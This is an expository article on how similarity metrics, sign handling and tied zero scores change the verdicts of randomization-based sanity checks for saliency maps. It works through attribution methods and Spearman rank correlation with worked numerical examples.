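# How similarity metrics and sign handling change the verdicts of saliency sanity checks

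## How the randomization test compares two saliency maps

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each pixel or other input feature, meant to measure how much each feature mattered to a neural network's output. For an image classifier, software usually draws the array as a heatmap over the image. Researchers also call the map an attribution map, and the procedure that produces it an attribution method. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes the network and the input and returns one importance score per feature.

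Nobody knows the right map for a given prediction. A saliency method has to account for a single number with thousands of scores, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, infinitely many maps would fit. A poor method can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, especially if its heatmaps trace the outline of the dog in a photograph. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that takes little compute. They replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. It should change if it explains what the network learned. If it stays the same, it must depend on something else, such as the edges in the photograph, which an ordinary edge detector can find without the network.

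The randomization test requires a way to decide whether two saliency maps are the same. Researchers use several, and they give conflicting results. The conflicts depend partly on how each method computes its scores.

### The attribution methods

A classifier gives each class $c$ a raw score $S_c(x)$, the logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient map is the derivative of the logit with respect to the input,

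$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

so each entry measures how fast the logit rises or falls as one pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues used such maps for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look like static. To reduce the static, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the results. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

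Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. The reasoning is clearest for a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), needs a baseline $x'$ as well, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is often a black picture. The score of pixel $i$ is

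$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients averages a pixel's gradient along a straight line from a black baseline image to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value, $(x_i - x'_i)$. The scores add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is called the input multiplier. It contains no weights, so randomizing the network doesn't change it, and a pixel whose value equals its baseline scores zero whatever the network has learned.

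Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the gradient calculation. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. When Guided Backpropagation computes gradients from the logit back to the pixels, it also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. Its maps are sharp and often look like line drawings.

With Grad-CAM, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take their scores from the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small grids $A^k$, each responding to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then forms

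$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where the outer ReLU discards everything negative. For VGG, a standard image classifier, $L$ has only 14 by 14 cells, and software has to enlarge it before anyone can lay it over the image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation. The method redistributes the output score backward, layer by layer, under rules that keep the total constant. One common version, the ε-rule, reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its sums). Sarpong and Commey (2026) include this result in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Of these methods, only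 Grad-CAM can never produce a negative score.

### Randomizing the network

The parameter test holds one image and one class fixed. In its cascading form, the tester randomizes the network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and computes a new map after each layer until no trained weights remain. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. At each step, they compared the randomized map with the trained map, which the same method produces for the intact network.

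Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the comparison as

$$\hat q = \rho(e, \hat e_l),$$

where $e$ is the trained map, $\hat e_l$ the map after randomization down to layer $l$, and $\rho$ "a similarity function". Most of the trouble lies in $\rho$, and in what people do to $e$ and $\hat e_l$ before they apply it. The order of the layers matters too. Randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the cascade, and strong activations there continue to dominate what the upper layers compute. Hedström and colleagues conclude that even a faithful method may change little halfway down, and they prefer to start from the bottom or to look only at the fully randomized network.

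The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorized those labels, then compares its saliency maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps barely differ between the two networks, the method cannot be explaining the relation between images and labels.

Passing either test means only that the map depends on the weights or on the labels. The map can still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

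### From two maps to a verdict

In this example, a saliency method scores the red, green and blue channels of each pixel in a four-pixel colour image, once for the trained network and once after full randomization. The scores are invented, and chosen to make the effect as large as possible.

| Pixel | Trained (R, G, B) | Randomized (R, G, B) | Channel sum, trained | Channel sum, randomized | Largest absolute value, trained | Largest absolute value, randomized |
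|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 | −0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A heatmap needs one score per pixel, so the scores from the three channels must be combined. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the channels. Adding the channels instead lets positive and negative scores cancel. In the table, the largest absolute values put the pixels in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for both networks. The sums put them in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 for the trained network and the exact reverse, 2, 4, 3, 1, for the randomized one. Spearman rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it is +1 for the largest absolute values and −1 for the sums.

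Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) describe an example of this kind of cancellation in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They applied integrated gradients to a text classifier, where each word enters the network as a long vector, and summed the scores along that vector to get one score per word. They give the cancellation of positive and negative scores as one reason their text maps responded more strongly to randomization than their image maps.

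One can also drop the signs after summing the channels. The trained map becomes 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and the randomized map 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.2. Pixels 1 and 2 swap ranks between the maps, as do pixels 3 and 4, so the rank correlation is 0.6. The same pair of maps now has three scores, each from a defensible treatment.

Dropping signs can be reasonable. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and they suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can produce gradients of opposite sign for the same class. On MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white, they think the sign does carry information. Sometimes the saliency method removes the sign before the maps are compared. Smilkov and colleagues define SmoothGrad as an average of signed gradients, whereas Sarpong and Commey average the absolute values,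 so two papers could both report a test of "SmoothGrad" and mean different maps.

The test then rescales both maps, because raw scores from two networks can differ enormously in size. According to Hedström and colleagues, the original test scaled each map by its own minimum and maximum. They object that these two extremes vary almost arbitrarily from method to method, and they favour dividing by the square root of the average squared score. In the four-pixel example, mapping the signed sums onto the range from 0 to 1 moves a score of zero to 0.4/1.2 = 0.33 in the trained map and to 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 in the randomized one. This preserves the order of the pixels, and therefore the rank correlation, but it may well change the result of a measure that uses the values themselves.

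The test requires choosing a measure of similarity between the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used four: Spearman rank correlation with absolute values, Spearman rank correlation without them, the structural similarity index (SSIM), and the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG). SSIM compares two images window by window, and HOG records the edge directions in each part of a map. Adebayo and colleagues computed these last two measures only for ImageNet maps, since both suit natural images better than digits. Later work has not settled on a standard set. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions SSIM and correlation but allows "any suitable similarity metric".

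Each pair of maps gives one similarity value, and a published result is normally an average over many images, sometimes over several random draws of the weights too. A randomized network can give a map with the same score everywhere, which leaves no ranking to correlate. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which averages over 565 images, assigns a constant map a similarity of 0, the value for a perfectly unrelated map. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) treats the rank correlation of near-constant maps as undefined. Assigning 0 pulls the average toward a pass, while treating the correlation as undefined leaves a gap in the results.

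The result is a curve of average similarity against the number of randomized layers, which has to be judged a pass or a fail. The 2018 paper set no numerical threshold. Its rule of thumb, as Hedström and colleagues restate it, is that the faster the similarity drops, the more faithful the method. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, the rank correlation for the steering output of a driving network fell from 1.00 to 0.56 at full randomization, after a low of 0.44 on the way. The paper treats this as evidence that the map depends substantially on the weights, and attributes the remaining correlation to the geometry of the input. That may be right, but 0.56 is a fairly strong correlation with the map from a network that has learned nothing, and a stricter judge could call the same curve a failure.

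The only explicit cut-off in this group of papers is far more lenient. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomizing that layer brings SSIM below 0.99, so a method passes even if its map still scores 0.95. The threshold comes from a table that relates SSIM to how similar two images look to people, and the stated reason for it is that the map should show at least a minimal change.

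### Opposite answers for the same maps

The main verdict in 2018 was that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Kokhlikyan and colleagues accept that integrated gradients fails on images and blame the input multiplier. In *A Note About* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, blame how the testers processed the maps. In their table of methods, Sarpong and Commey give a "pass" to gradient times input, which is a one-step approximation of integrated gradients with a black baseline, and only a "partial" to Grad-CAM.

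Some of this comes from different networks and data, but the conflict also appears within a single experiment. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanation map, and tests that map under full randomization. The cosine similarity between the trained and randomized maps was 0.963, close to its maximum of 1, but their rank correlation was negative. The overlap among the top tenth of image patches was 0.109, when chance alone would give about 0.10. Someone using only the cosine would conclude that the map ignores the weights, while someone using only the ranks would conclude that it depends on them entirely.

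## What the sign of an attribution means and what absolute values discard

A saliency map gives the location of important pixels (those with scores far from zero), the direction of each pixel's effect (the sign of its score), and the effect's size. Suppose a map of five pixels has the scores 6, −5, 1, 0 and 0. Pixels 1 and 2 matter most, and their effects have opposite signs. The scores add up to 2, which under integrated gradients is the logit minus its value at the baseline. Taking absolute values changes the scores to 6, 5, 1, 0 and 0. This keeps the location but loses the direction, and the new total of 12 doesn't correspond to anything in the network. Dividing every score by the largest one would instead keep the location and direction but lose the size.

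Randomizing a network's weights can change one property of an attribution map, such as its signs, without changing others, such as which pixels it highlights. Much of the disagreement over the 2018 test concerns methods whose maps highlight the same pixels after randomization but with different signs.

### What a negative score means

In a gradient map, a negative score means that the logit would rise if the pixel's value went down. *A matter of attitude* (2023) uses this reading to argue for two separate pictures, one of the pixels to brighten and one of the pixels to darken, because a single mixed picture can be confusing. Neither picture shows evidence against the class. In the dark ball example, the ball's pixels have negative gradients but are still part of the reason for the answer. The signs mean the same thing in SmoothGrad when it averages signed gradients.

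Researchers disagree about what negative gradients mean. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) sorts earlier work into three groups: some discard negative gradients as irrelevant to the target class, some hold that their meaning depends on the data, and some treat them as marking the target class's own features. The paper counts a large gradient of either sign as important and notes a lack of experiments on what negative gradients contribute alone.

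For gradient times input and integrated gradients, a negative score means that the feature lowered the logit relative to the baseline. The sign of the score can differ from the sign of the gradient. Suppose the logit is $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the input is $(0.5, -0.5)$ and the baseline is zero. Negative inputs are common because software often shifts pixel values so that mid-grey is near zero. The gradient is $(3, -2)$, and gradient times input gives $(1.5, 1.0)$, which sums to the logit, 2.5. Feature 2 has a negative gradient because lowering it further would raise the logit, and a positive contribution because its value is already below the baseline. With a black baseline and no pixel darker than black, the multiplier $x_i - x'_i$ can't be negative, so the sign of an integrated gradient is the sign of the average gradient on the path from black to the photograph.

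In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the gradient a local attribution because it describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input. They call a feature's contribution relative to a baseline a global attribution. They describe the usual display as red for features that raise the output and blue for features that suppress it.

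The scores from layer-wise relevance propagation are also contributions. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies the method to text classifiers, describes each score as showing whether a part of the input counts for the class, counts against it or plays no part. The scores always add up to the classifier's output, so if the output is 10 and the negative scores total −4, the positive scores must total 14.

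Guided Backpropagation can also produce negative scores, because the first-layer weights, which lie between the first ReLUs and the pixels, can be negative. The meaning of these negative scores is unclear, since the altered calculation no longer yields a derivative or a contribution.

Grad-CAM maps have no negative scores because a final ReLU removes them. According to Selvaraju and colleagues, negative values before that step indicate confusion between several classes present in the image, and leaving out the ReLU raised their localization error by 15.3%. A zero in a Grad-CAM map may therefore mark an irrelevant region or one that favours another class. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) notes that some software also ignores negative gradients when it computes the weights $\alpha_k$, and still calls the result Grad-CAM. Taking absolute values does not change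 a Grad-CAM map, so signed and absolute comparisons always agree.

### The argument over absolute values

The case for absolute values is that the test should show whether the map people look at depends on the network, and that map is often unsigned. Ancona and colleagues describe the original saliency maps as the absolute value of the gradient, and according to *A matter of attitude* most implementations take absolute values. The case also rests on signs in a random network being arbitrary. If the output weights are random, the logit for "dog" is as likely to fall as to rise when a given pixel gets brighter, so two maps can pick out exactly the same pixels and disagree about signs by chance. *Playing the network backward* gives a reason of this kind for comparing absolute scores. A signed comparison would therefore make a method look sensitive to the weights merely because random weights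 give random signs.

The premise that people look at unsigned maps holds for gradient maps, but it is weaker for integrated gradients and relevance propagation, whose maps often show sign in red and blue.

Sundararajan and Taly argue against taking absolute values because the sign of an integrated gradient distinguishes pixels that support the prediction from pixels that oppose it. Without the sign, a map and its exact negative become identical, even though the pixels that support the prediction in one oppose it in the other. High similarity between absolute maps therefore shows that the highlighted locations survived randomization, but not whether the explanation did. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object to absolute values in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They argue that the test is unfair to faithful maps, which keep some structure while the lower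 layers are still trained, and that it is most unfair when it uses absolute scores.

Experiments on whether signs are useful have given mixed results. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) introduced FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of a network, and tested it by deleting pixels that support "8" and count against "3" to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. A version of FullGrad without absolute values did better than the standard version and every other method compared. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) scored each method with its negative values kept, set to zero or made absolute, and chose the option that best captured the relevant information. For integrated gradients, absolute values worked best, which is evidence against the view that its sign is indispensable.

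These results are compatible because the tasks need different information. Turning an 8 into a 3 requires the direction of each pixel's effect, while finding the relevant inputs may require only their location. Similarly, a sanity check on absolute maps can test whether the location depends on the weights, but not whether the direction does.

### Pictures that keep the sign

Sundararajan and Taly proposed showing positive and negative integrated gradients in separate colour channels. They did this for handwritten digits from MNIST while randomizing the network layer by layer, always for the digit's original label. Different parts of an 8 flipped from positive to negative, which a heatmap of absolute values would not show. The trained network's map highlighted entire strokes, while the randomized networks' maps looked disjointed.

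Under each picture they printed the sum of its scores, which approximates the image's logit minus a black image's logit. The sum approached 0 as randomization proceeded. This can't be seen in the pictures, because the software rescales each one so that its smallest score becomes 0 and its largest becomes 255.

The falling sum is weaker evidence than the flipping strokes because it partly reflects how small the replacement weights were. The test drew new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and after the first step of the cascade the sum is proportional to the new output weights. If those weights had been ten times larger, the sum would have been ten times larger too, but every picture and ranking would have stayed the same.

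Sundararajan and Taly were responding to an earlier workshop paper. The full paper that followed, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), shows maps both as absolute values and in diverging colours, which distinguish positive from negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues normalized all maps to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge in a footnote that this can hide particular properties of a method, such as integrated gradients adding up to the output, but argue that such properties won't affect how people perceive the maps.

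This is a reasonable reply about the sum, because nobody can read a total off a heatmap, but it doesn't address the sign, which a heatmap with a diverging color scale does show. Adebayo and colleagues saw the signs change when they compared a network trained on correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. They thought an analyst could still mistake the second network's integrated gradients for a legitimate explanation because the shape of the digit remained so clear. Neither paper tested this prediction on viewers. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and that visualization needs more work. A follow-up, *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019), found that naive visualizations may not reflect the attributions faithfully.

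### Why signed correlations average to zero

When Adebayo and colleagues compared signed maps, the rank correlation for integrated gradients and gradient times input fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Sundararajan and Taly also saw it fall to 0.0 on MNIST. These results do not establish that signs should be kept, because the average correlation for these methods would be zero even if randomization had left the spatial pattern intact, as the following calculation shows.

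The logit for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the activations $h_j(x)$ in the layer below, plus a constant:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_j v_j h_j(x) + b .$$

Call a method linear in the logit if its map for such a sum is the same weighted sum of the maps $M_j$ that it gives for the individual activations:

$$M(v) = \sum_j v_j M_j .$$

The gradient, SmoothGrad with signed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients are all linear in this sense. (The constant $b$ has a gradient of zero and drops out.) Relevance propagation under the ε-rule is linear too where it reduces to gradient times input. Reversing the sign of every output weight then reverses the map:

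$$M(-v) = -M(v).$$

A reversed map has reversed ranks. The pixel that ranked $r$-th among $n$ pixels now ranks $(n+1-r)$-th, so the Spearman rank correlation with the trained map $e$ keeps its size and changes sign:

$$\rho\big(e, M(-v)\big) = -\rho\big(e, M(v)\big).$$

If the distribution of the new output weights is symmetric about zero, $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely. They give opposite correlations, so the correlation averages exactly zero over draws. This holds at every step of the cascade, because the argument doesn't depend on whether the lower layers are still trained or already random. The truncated normal distribution in the 2018 test and the normal distribution that *Playing the network backward* draws weights from are both symmetric about zero.

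The signed correlation between trained and randomized maps can average zero even when every randomized map has the same pattern as the trained map, up to sign. Suppose the logit depends on a single activation, so that the randomized map is always the trained map times a number, and only the sign of that number varies. The signed correlation is then +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the randomized map is instead pure noise over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the rank correlation also averages zero, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{783}$, or about 0.04.

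| Randomized map | Average signed correlation | Standard deviation over draws | Average size of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pattern with a random overall sign | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent noise on 784 pixels | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

An average signed score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a map depends on the weights. Readers can tell these two rows apart only if the paper also reports the spread over draws or the average absolute correlation.

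Averaging over a few draws doesn't help much. With five draws, the correlations in the extreme case are five random signs, and their average is −0.2 or 0.2 with probability 20/32, or about 63%. A low average over images from a single draw is somewhat more informative, because symmetry doesn't force any one draw to give zero. But it could still mean either that each image scored near zero or that positive and negative scores cancelled between images.

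The 2018 results fit this account. On Inception v3, the signed curves for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincide, even though the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible in the last two methods' maps after several blocks had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues took this mismatch as a reason to distrust visual inspection, but it is at least as much a reason to distrust the average signed correlation, which was the same for maps that look quite different.

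*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a graph-based model of the Earth system. It randomizes the model's weights with five different seeds and, for each target, displays the seed whose map correlates most with the trained model's. This is a sensible precaution if the maps keep their signs. In the extreme case above, the highest of five correlations is +1 with probability 31/32, while for pure noise on 784 pixels it is typically about 0.04. However, the maximum doesn't show how much the five correlations vary.

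Computing the signed correlation for each draw and then taking its absolute value also meets the objection about arbitrary signs, without merging supporting and opposing pixels. Suppose the trained map is 4, 3, 2, 1. If the randomized map is −4, −3, −2, −1, the signed correlation is −1, so its absolute value is 1, the same as the correlation of the absolute maps. If the randomized map is 4, −3, 2, −1, the signed correlation is 0.4, while the absolute maps still correlate perfectly. The absolute value of the signed correlation therefore stays the same when the whole map changes sign, but changes when only some pixels do. This seems closer to what both sides want, though it doesn't show whether the whole map's sign was reversed.

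The symmetry argument applies only to the raw logit, because a probability isn't linear in the output weights. It also doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM or the relevance rules that weight positive and negative contributions differently. Suppose Grad-CAM's weighted sum over four cells is 4, 3, 2, 1 before the final ReLU, and randomization multiplies it by a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the number is positive, the correlation with the trained map is 1. If it is negative, the ReLU sets every cell to zero, and the convention in *Playing the network backward* assigns this constant map a similarity of 0. The average is 0.5. A chart of average signed correlations therefore can't rank the methods fairly, because symmetry pulls the averages for the gradient and integrated gradients to zero but not the average for Grad-CAM.

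### When positive scores dominate

The symmetry argument assumes that the tester explains the same class before and after randomization. This matters because, under certain conditions, the positive scores in a map outweigh the negative ones with or without randomization, as Binder and colleagues prove in their supplement.

The pixel scores are guaranteed to have a positive total if the network uses ReLU units and has no positive bias terms, the logit being explained is positive, and the method is additive and assigns no score to bias terms. A method is additive if the score of an active unit is the sum of the scores it passes to its inputs. The proof works backward from the output. Because the logit is positive and its bias is zero or less, the weighted activations below it have a positive sum, and so do their scores. Each ReLU unit in that layer either outputs zero and passes no score down,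 or has inputs whose positive contributions exceed the negative ones. The total therefore stays positive at every layer down to the pixels. Large positive biases break the result if the method assigns scores to them. Integrated gradients has a similar property because it satisfies completeness, so its total is positive whenever the image scores higher than the baseline.

The result concerns totals, so most pixels can still be negative. For example, one pixel with a score of 10 and nine with scores of −1 have a total of 1. A rank correlation gives all ten pixels equal weight, so two signed maps can both have positive totals without correlating.

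If the output layer has no bias terms, a random network's logit for a fixed class is negative in half of all draws, and the condition fails in those draws. A tester who instead explains whichever class the randomized network ranks highest almost always gets a positive logit. With ten classes and independent, symmetric output weights, all ten logits are negative in only one draw out of 1,024. In the extreme case of a single activation, which is never negative after a ReLU, the top class has a positive output weight in nearly every draw, so the randomized map is a positive multiple of the trained one. Explaining the top class instead of a fixed one therefore raises the average signed correlation from 0 to almost 1, even though the method and image are the same.

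## Spearman rank correlation and the effect of shared zeros

Spearman rank correlation has been part of the randomization test from the start. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used no other measure in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, the workshop paper that preceded the full study. They reasoned that a saliency map is useful because it ranks the parts of the input by relevance, so two maps should be compared by their rankings. Each point on their curves is an average over 200 images. The reply by Sundararajan and Taly addresses absolute values and how the coefficient treats pixels that score exactly zero.

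### Ranks and ties

To compute the coefficient, software sorts the $n$ scores of a map from lowest to highest and replaces each score with its position in that order, which is its rank. It does the same for the second map. The coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2\,\sum_i (Q_i-\bar Q)^2}} .$$

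$R_i$ and $Q_i$ are the ranks of pixel $i$ in the trained and the randomized map, and the mean rank in each map is $(n+1)/2$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

Pixels with equal scores each get the average of the positions they occupy, so two pixels tied for third and fourth place both get rank 3.5. Textbooks often give the shortcut $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2/\big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks. This formula is exact only if there are no ties.

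Consider two maps of six pixels. The scores are invented, and pixels 5 and 6 score zero in both maps.

| Pixel | Trained score | Randomized score | Signed rank, trained | Signed rank, randomized | Absolute rank, trained | Absolute rank, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
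| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The ranks in each column average 3.5, and their squared differences from 3.5 add up to 17. For the signed maps, the products of the paired differences are 3.75, −6.25, −2.25, 3.75, 0 and 0. These add up to −1, so the coefficient is −1/17, or −0.06. For the absolute maps, the products are 1.25, 3.75, −0.25, −0.75, 4 and 4. These add up to 12, so the coefficient is 12/17, or 0.71.

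Pixels 5 and 6 contribute 8 of that 12. If the tester drops them and ranks the absolute scores of the other four pixels, the coefficient is exactly 0. The zeros have no effect on the signed coefficient because, with two positive and two negative scores, they fall at the average rank.

### What the coefficient ignores

The formula doesn't use pixel positions. Scrambling both maps in the same way leaves the coefficient unchanged, even if the bird becomes unrecognizable in both. But shifting one map sideways by a single pixel can lower the coefficient a lot if the map consists of fine lines, although a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

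The coefficient is also unaffected by any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. The maps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 4000 have the same ranks, though a heatmap of the second would show only one bright dot. The coefficient gives every pixel the same weight, too. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 in all. The hundred brightest pixels of a map may be all that a viewer looks at, but they are about 0.1% of the ranking, so the order of the faint background affects the coefficient far more.

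### Deriving the effect of shared zeros

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the rest have positive scores that are unrelated between the maps. For a large image, we can divide the ranks by the number of pixels $n$, so that they run from 0 to 1 and average 1/2.

The zeros occupy the bottom of both rankings, from 0 to $p$. They all tie, so each has the relative rank $p/2$, which is $(1-p)/2$ below the average. The remaining pixels spread evenly from $p$ to 1. Their mean is $(1+p)/2$, which is $p/2$ above the average. Since the two maps are unrelated on the non-zero pixels, only the group means contribute to the covariance:

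$$p\left(\frac{1-p}{2}\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{4}.$$

The variance of the ranks in either map has the same term, plus the spread of the non-zero pixels around their own mean, $(1-p)\cdot(1-p)^2/12$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2} = \frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}.$$

The Spearman correlation is 0.86 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $p = 0.8$, although the maps share only the location of their zeros.

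If the non-zero pixels do have a rank correlation $r$ among themselves, the same steps give

$$\rho = \frac{3p + (1-p)^2\, r}{1+p+p^2}.$$

| Share of shared zeros | Non-zero pixels in reverse order ($r=-1$) | Non-zero pixels unrelated ($r=0$) | Non-zero pixels in the same order ($r=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.46 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.967 | 0.984 | 1 |

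With 80% shared zeros, then, the coefficient can't fall below 0.967, even if randomization turns the ranking of every other pixel upside down.

*Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (Arends, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for data with many zeros, such as insurance claims, that leads to the same result. When the zeros of the two variables coincide exactly, the formula reduces to $3p(1-p) + (1-p)^3 r$, and dividing by its largest possible value, $1-p^3$, gives the expression above. The paper's version of the coefficient omits this division, so at $p = 0.8$ unrelated maps would score 0.48 out of a maximum of 0.488, while the usual software computes 0.98. *Rank-based concordance for zero-inflated data* (2025) also warns that ties shrink the attainable range, so readers need to know the coefficient's bounds to judge the strength of an association.

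If every score in one of the maps is zero, the Python library SciPy returns "not a number" and a warning. If a tester records this result as 0, the score for a pair of maps with 99% shared zeros drops from almost exactly 1 to 0 when the remaining 1% of scores in one map also become zero.

### Zeros and near-zeros

The effect is this strong only if the shared scores are exactly zero. Suppose the background pixels instead have positive scores too faint to see, ordered independently at random in each map and all lower than the scores of the other pixels. The covariance of the ranks is still $p(1-p)/4$, but the variance of a ranking without ties is 1/12. The coefficient is therefore $3p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 at $p = 0.8$, about half its value with exact zeros.

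Near-zero scores can thus raise or lower the coefficient. If two maps are otherwise unrelated, a background that is faint in both raises it, which is why *GNN-VIEW* uses Pearson correlation for its model of the Earth system. If the maps otherwise agree, the random order of the faint scores lowers it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open language models can explain closed ones, computed attributions for GPT-4o twice. The two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.953 but a Spearman correlation of 0.869, and the paper explains the difference by the many near-zero scores, whose order was not reproducible.

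Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of exactly zero. Its SmoothGrad version adds noise to the image first, so if the baseline stays black, a background pixel has a small non-zero multiplier in every noisy copy and the ties disappear. This alone may explain why a chart shows a lower absolute correlation for the smoothed version.

### Maps with positive and negative scores

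In a signed map the zeros lie between the negative and the positive scores. Let $q_1$ be the share of positive scores among the non-zero pixels of the trained map, and $q_2$ the same share for the randomized map. In a map with share $q$, the zeros lie at a distance of $(1-p)(\tfrac12 - q)$ from the average rank, and the non-zero pixels have a mean distance of $p(q-\tfrac12)$. If the maps are unrelated on the non-zero pixels, the covariance is $p(1-p)(q_1-\tfrac12)(q_2-\tfrac12)$. The variance, $(1-p^3)/12$, doesn't depend on $q$. The result is

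$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}\,(2q_1-1)(2q_2-1).$$

The first factor is the score of two unrelated absolute maps, and the other two measure how far each map is from an even balance of signs. If either map is balanced, the shared zeros contribute nothing, however many there are. If one sign dominates both maps, the effect returns. At $p = 0.8$:

| Positive share, trained map | Positive share, randomized map | Expected signed coefficient |
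|---|---|---|
| 50% | any | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.98 |
| 90% | 10% | −0.63 |

If a tester explains the class that the randomized network ranks highest, both maps are more likely to have positive totals, and so perhaps a majority of positive values. In that case, keeping the signs does not necessarily protect against shared zeros.

When the signs are balanced and $p = 0.8$, positive scores occupy the top tenth of the ranking, negative scores the bottom tenth, and zeros everything in between. A pixel that stays positive can move by at most a tenth of the ranking, while a pixel that changes sign must move past all the zeros. The sign therefore accounts for almost all the variance in the ranks (99.6%). If two maps have the same zeros and the same signs, the signed coefficient is 0.996 even when the sizes of their scores are unrelated. If only three quarters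 of the signs match, it is about 0.5. The signed coefficient here mostly measures whether the signs match, and the absolute coefficient whether the zeros match. The relative sizes of the nonzero scores have little effect on either.

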